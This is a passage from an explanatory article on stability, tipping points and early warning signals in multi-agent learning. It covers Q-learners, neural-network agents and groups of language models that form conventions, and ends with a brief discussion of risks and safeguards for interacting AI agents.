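With many agents, it may be enough to monitor a few well-chosen ones. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) compared possible warning signals in simulated networks, including models of interacting species and spreading infections. Averaging the variances of selected units generally gave a better warning than averages that included covariances between units. The simulations did not include learning agents, but the same mathematics applies close to a stable joint policy. A designer who knows the Jacobian can calculate the expected variances and covariances, and so could work out in advance which agents to monitor.

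The observer also needs a long record of updates. If a policy follows the simple model above for N updates, the relative error in its estimated recovery rate is about √(2/(rN)), so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 50 times the recovery time 1/r. For the stag hunters with a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 6,000 updates at T = 0.20 and 52,000 at T = 0.278. The temperature has to stay almost constant during this time, so a designer who raises it on a normal training schedule may pass the fold before the signal becomes clear.

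Warning signs are harder to detect for an outsider who sees only the agent's actions. If an agent hunts stag 95% of the time, the share observed over 100 rounds will typically vary by about two percentage points by chance. This variation hides small changes in the policy. A developer can avoid the problem by recording the agent's action values or probabilities directly.

Unlike beekeepers, developers can also copy their agents. They can slightly change the copies' policies, let the copies keep learning and measure how long the policies take to return to where they were. Comparing these copies with undisturbed ones run on the same random numbers would remove much of the noise. The tests should include disturbances that push all the agents in the same direction and others that push them in opposite directions, since the agents may recover slowly from only one kind.

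The copies must include everything that affects learning, such as stored experience and values for rarely used actions. The observer should also check whether the warning signs give any information beyond the average behaviour. Between T = 0.20 and T = 0.278, the share of hare hunting rises from 0.8% to 6.7%, which may be easier to notice than a change in variance.

### Why a warning doesn't reveal the next outcome

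The recovery rate depends only on how learning responds to small changes around the current policy. The next outcome depends on the path learners take after leaving that policy, and this path may lead to a distant part of the policy space. Two games can therefore have the same recovery rate at the current policy but different outcomes elsewhere.

Slow recovery can therefore precede a change for the worse or for the better. In the Stag Hunt, it comes before stag hunters switch to hare. In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, it comes before defectors start to cooperate. A designer who lowered exploration in response to that warning would keep them defecting.

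Near the Stag Hunt's fold, the covariances between agents also show that the agents are most likely to move together. They don't show whether the agents will hunt more stag or less, because random deviations occur in both directions. In the matching game, even complete knowledge of the rules isn't enough to predict which action the agents will settle on, because that depends on chance.

To find the next outcome, a designer has to solve the learning equations beyond the threshold or run copies of the agents there. Copies of the stag hunters would have to run at a temperature slightly above 0.28 for several thousand updates, because they can linger near where the old outcome was and appear stable at first.

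## Do neural-network and language-model agents show the same behaviour?

Neural-network and language-model agents show some of the same behaviour. Neural networks settle or cycle in small games much as simpler learners do, and groups of language models can have several stable outcomes with tipping points between them. But most of the language-model experiments don't involve learning in the strict sense, and there is little sign of chaos in either kind of system.

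### What a neural network changes

In the grid experiment by Weng and Lee, an agent sees its own last action and those of its four neighbours, which is five bits. A table would need 64 values, one for each of the two actions in each of 32 situations. Their network instead has about 770 adjustable weights, each of which usually affects many situations. Large language models have billions of weights.

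With a network, the joint policy no longer determines the next learning step. Suppose an agent's log-odds of cooperating are the product of two weights, u and v. Then u = 1, v = 1 gives the same policy as u = 0.1, v = 10. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the log-odds change in proportion to u² + v². This is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so an agent with the second pair learns about 50 times as fast.

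Weng and Lee's network trains on random samples from a buffer of 90,000 experiences, about 100 steps' worth for 900 agents. It also calculates its targets with an older copy of itself, which it replaces every 2,000 steps. The state of this learning system therefore includes the weights, the older copy and the buffer.

When agents store their action values in tables, researchers can derive equations for large groups. Geng, Barfuss and Chen do this in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* by tracking how action values are distributed across a population. Neural-network and language-model agents can each have hundreds or billions of interdependent weights, so it is usually more practical to run them and measure what they do.

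### Measuring the stability of trained networks

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the agents' weights as the state of the system. Each agent's next weights depend on all the agents' current weights, plus random effects from exploration, the environment and the sampling of gradients. Because of this randomness, the weights never stop moving completely. The long-run behaviour is therefore a distribution of weights, which they estimate by discarding the early part of each run. They use four measures:

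- The spread of the weights is small near a fixed point.
- The largest Lyapunov exponent comes from finding two moments when the learners were in nearly the same state, then measuring how quickly the paths that followed separated.
- A recurrence plot marks every pair of times when the learners were in nearly the same state. Regularly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle.
- The correlation dimension is about 0 for a fixed point and 1 for a cycle. A fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.

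They applied these measures to deep Q-networks in five environments, with eight runs each. In Chicken, each player gains by standing firm if the other yields, but both lose if neither yields. In Simple Spread, three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding.

| Environment | Spread of weights | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | About 0 | 0.44 |
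| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | About 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | About 0 | 0.76 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | About 0 | 0.44 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the networks settled in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly near mutual defection, and cycled in Matching Pennies. In Simple Spread, the networks stayed within a stable region but kept fluctuating. These results broadly agree with the replicator dynamics, although some starting points led to different outcomes.

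The positive exponent in Matching Pennies would normally suggest chaos, but the recurrence plot showed the regular diagonals of a cycle. Noise could explain the conflict. The method compares stretches of learning from different times, when the agents met different random events, and those events can separate the paths even if the learning rule isn't chaotic. Noise may also explain why the exponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma was about zero, although a stable fixed point should give a negative one. A cleaner test would be to run two copies of the agents, with slightly different weights, on the same random numbers.

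The networks also responded to their settings in ways the earlier theory wouldn't predict. When they explored by picking a random action with probability ε, they reached a fixed point in Matching Pennies if ε fell to zero, but cycled if a little exploration remained. But for softmax Q-learners in continuous time, any exploration stops the cycling. Raising the discount factor reduced the networks' cycling in Matching Pennies, whereas Goll and colleagues found that it started the swings of tabular Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

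### The breakdown of cooperation in a shared network

Weng and Lee's agents get 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D. Weng and Lee varied D from 0.10 to 0.40 and ran each setting 30 times. Each run had 95,000 training steps and then 5,000 test steps.

Cooperation fell with more early exploration, and it also fell as D rose. For each level of exploration, the researchers recorded the largest D at which agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time, and this threshold fell as exploration increased. Cooperation declined smoothly and the researchers chose the 55% level, so the threshold isn't a tipping point like the fold in the Stag Hunt. The decline looked much the same with 1,600 and 2,500 agents.

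To support their explanation that the shared network was at fault, Weng and Lee examined its action values. At D = 0.25, the difference between its values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased, but the values stayed finite, so training had not broken down numerically. At the test temperature of 0.10, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-valued action 73% likely, while a difference of 0.01 makes it only 52% likely. A vanishing difference would therefore mean that the agents had become almost indifferent, rather than committed to defection.

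The evidence from inside the network is less clear. As exploration increased, cooperation fell throughout, but activity in the hidden layer separated into two clusters more cleanly at moderate exploration and less cleanly at high exploration.

Two interventions test the explanation more directly. In the first, ten networks each controlled 90 randomly chosen agents, and the threshold for D partly recovered at high exploration. This suggests that smaller groups were less sensitive to exploration. But these agents cooperated much less overall, so Weng and Lee had to define their threshold at 15% cooperation instead of 55%.

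In the second intervention, all agents again shared one network, but it also received the current temperature and a measure of training progress. Cooperation then stayed stable or rose slightly as exploration increased. Either signal alone helped only over part of the range. This intervention is better evidence because it left the payoffs and the learning algorithm unchanged. Four neighbours may cooperate briefly by chance early in training but reliably later, and the original network could not distinguish the two cases.

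Training time could also have contributed. If the temperature starts higher and falls steadily over the same number of steps, agents spend less time learning at low temperatures. Extra training at the final temperature would show whether cooperation eventually recovers.

### Language models that adapt without training

A language model's behaviour can change through training, which has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. It can also change within a conversation, where the weights stay fixed and the model responds to the text it has been given. Only training is learning in the strict sense used for Q-learners. But the behaviour of a group of models with fixed weights can still settle, cycle or tip, because each model's output becomes part of the others' input. The experiments below all study such groups.

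Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a matching game in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 otherwise. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds but didn't mention a wider group. With each of four language models, the groups still came to agree on a single letter.

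Interaction also created preferences that were not visible in single agents. When agents based on one model could choose only Q or M, they picked M 51% of the time in their first round, which is consistent with no preference. By the third round they picked it 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except for the letters being swapped. Such small differences grow as agents meet others who already tend to pick M.

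Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The ordinary agents come close to learning, since they respond to remembered rewards. But they forget everything older than five rounds, and how they turn a given history into a choice never changes.

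Because that rule is fixed, researchers can measure it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the probability of each word for all 1,365 possible memories in a two-word game. If x(k) is the share of agents with memory k, then in a very large group

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) x(j) P(k | i, j), summing over all pairs of memories i and j.

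P(k | i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation averages out random variation, as a very large batch does for Q-learners.

The Jacobian test showed that one or both conventions were usually stable. In one set of simulations, the share of runs ending in the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. But for one pair of words, neither convention was stable in large groups of Llama-based agents, and the agents' choices kept changing. Flint and colleagues left open whether these changes form a regular cycle.

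*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds can differ greatly by direction. In one case, 3% of agents could overturn a convention, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

### Tipping points without memory or rewards

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed memory and rewards altogether. One agent at a time saw the current opinions of all the others and chose between two positions. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the log-odds of choosing the first were close to

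2β(m + h)

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority, and h is its own bias.

This is the softmax rule for the matching game, with temperature T = 1/(2β). Without a bias, two stable outcomes appear when β exceeds 1, which is the pitchfork at T = 0.5. With a bias h, the less favoured outcome vanishes in a fold once the bias is large enough. At β = 2, it survives for h between −0.27 and 0.27.

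De Marzo and colleagues confirmed the predicted hysteresis. When they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion on a question about gender classification. On renewable energy, where the models had a stronger bias, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. More than 60% of the opinion pairs had two stable outcomes with Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

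Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a post. An agent almost never shared it when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Calculations that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared gave wrong tipping points, while those that also used the number of contacts predicted the full simulations well. Agents couldn't stop sharing once they had started, so the experiment could not have produced cycles.

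*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a preregistered test with newer models, found a sharp switch between two outcomes, either of which could occur near the boundary. But the agents' behaviour was much more uniform than the equations assumed, so none of the nine conditions could test the main prediction.

All these groups faced simple choices, and in most of them every agent ran on the same model. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls language-model simulations of society "emerging but still unreliable", because the models can be inconsistent and biased. This is a bigger problem for researchers who use the models as stand-ins for people than for those who study AI agents themselves. But even for research on AI agents, the exact thresholds may not hold for other prompts or for groups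 that mix models.

### Are unstable dynamics a risk in real systems?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that AI agents respond to one another, often faster than people can intervene, and that many may run on the same few models and so make the same mistakes together. It also draws on research into cycles, chaos and sudden jumps in games.

Its examples from real markets mainly concern feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both offered a biology textbook for about $24 million. In the flash crash of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These cases show that interacting programs can do damage quickly, but they are weak evidence about learning because programs with fixed rules can also produce such loops.

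The evidence for chaos is even weaker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known example in frontier AI systems as of early 2025, and noted that most of the research used small, abstract games and simple algorithms. The newer experiments strengthen the case for tipping points much more than for chaos. They also show that testing agents one at a time can miss how a group will behave. But agreeing on a letter has no real consequences, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much harm a sudden change would do.

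The proposed safeguards include automatic pauses, limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, and rules that stop systems from updating at the same time. The two-route traffic game gives some support for staggering updates. If half the drivers updated one day and the other half the next, each correction near the equilibrium would be half as large, so the equilibrium would remain stable at twice the reaction strength. But limits on learning updates would not affect language models whose weights are fixed. De Marzo's groups also tipped even though agents changed their opinions one at a time.
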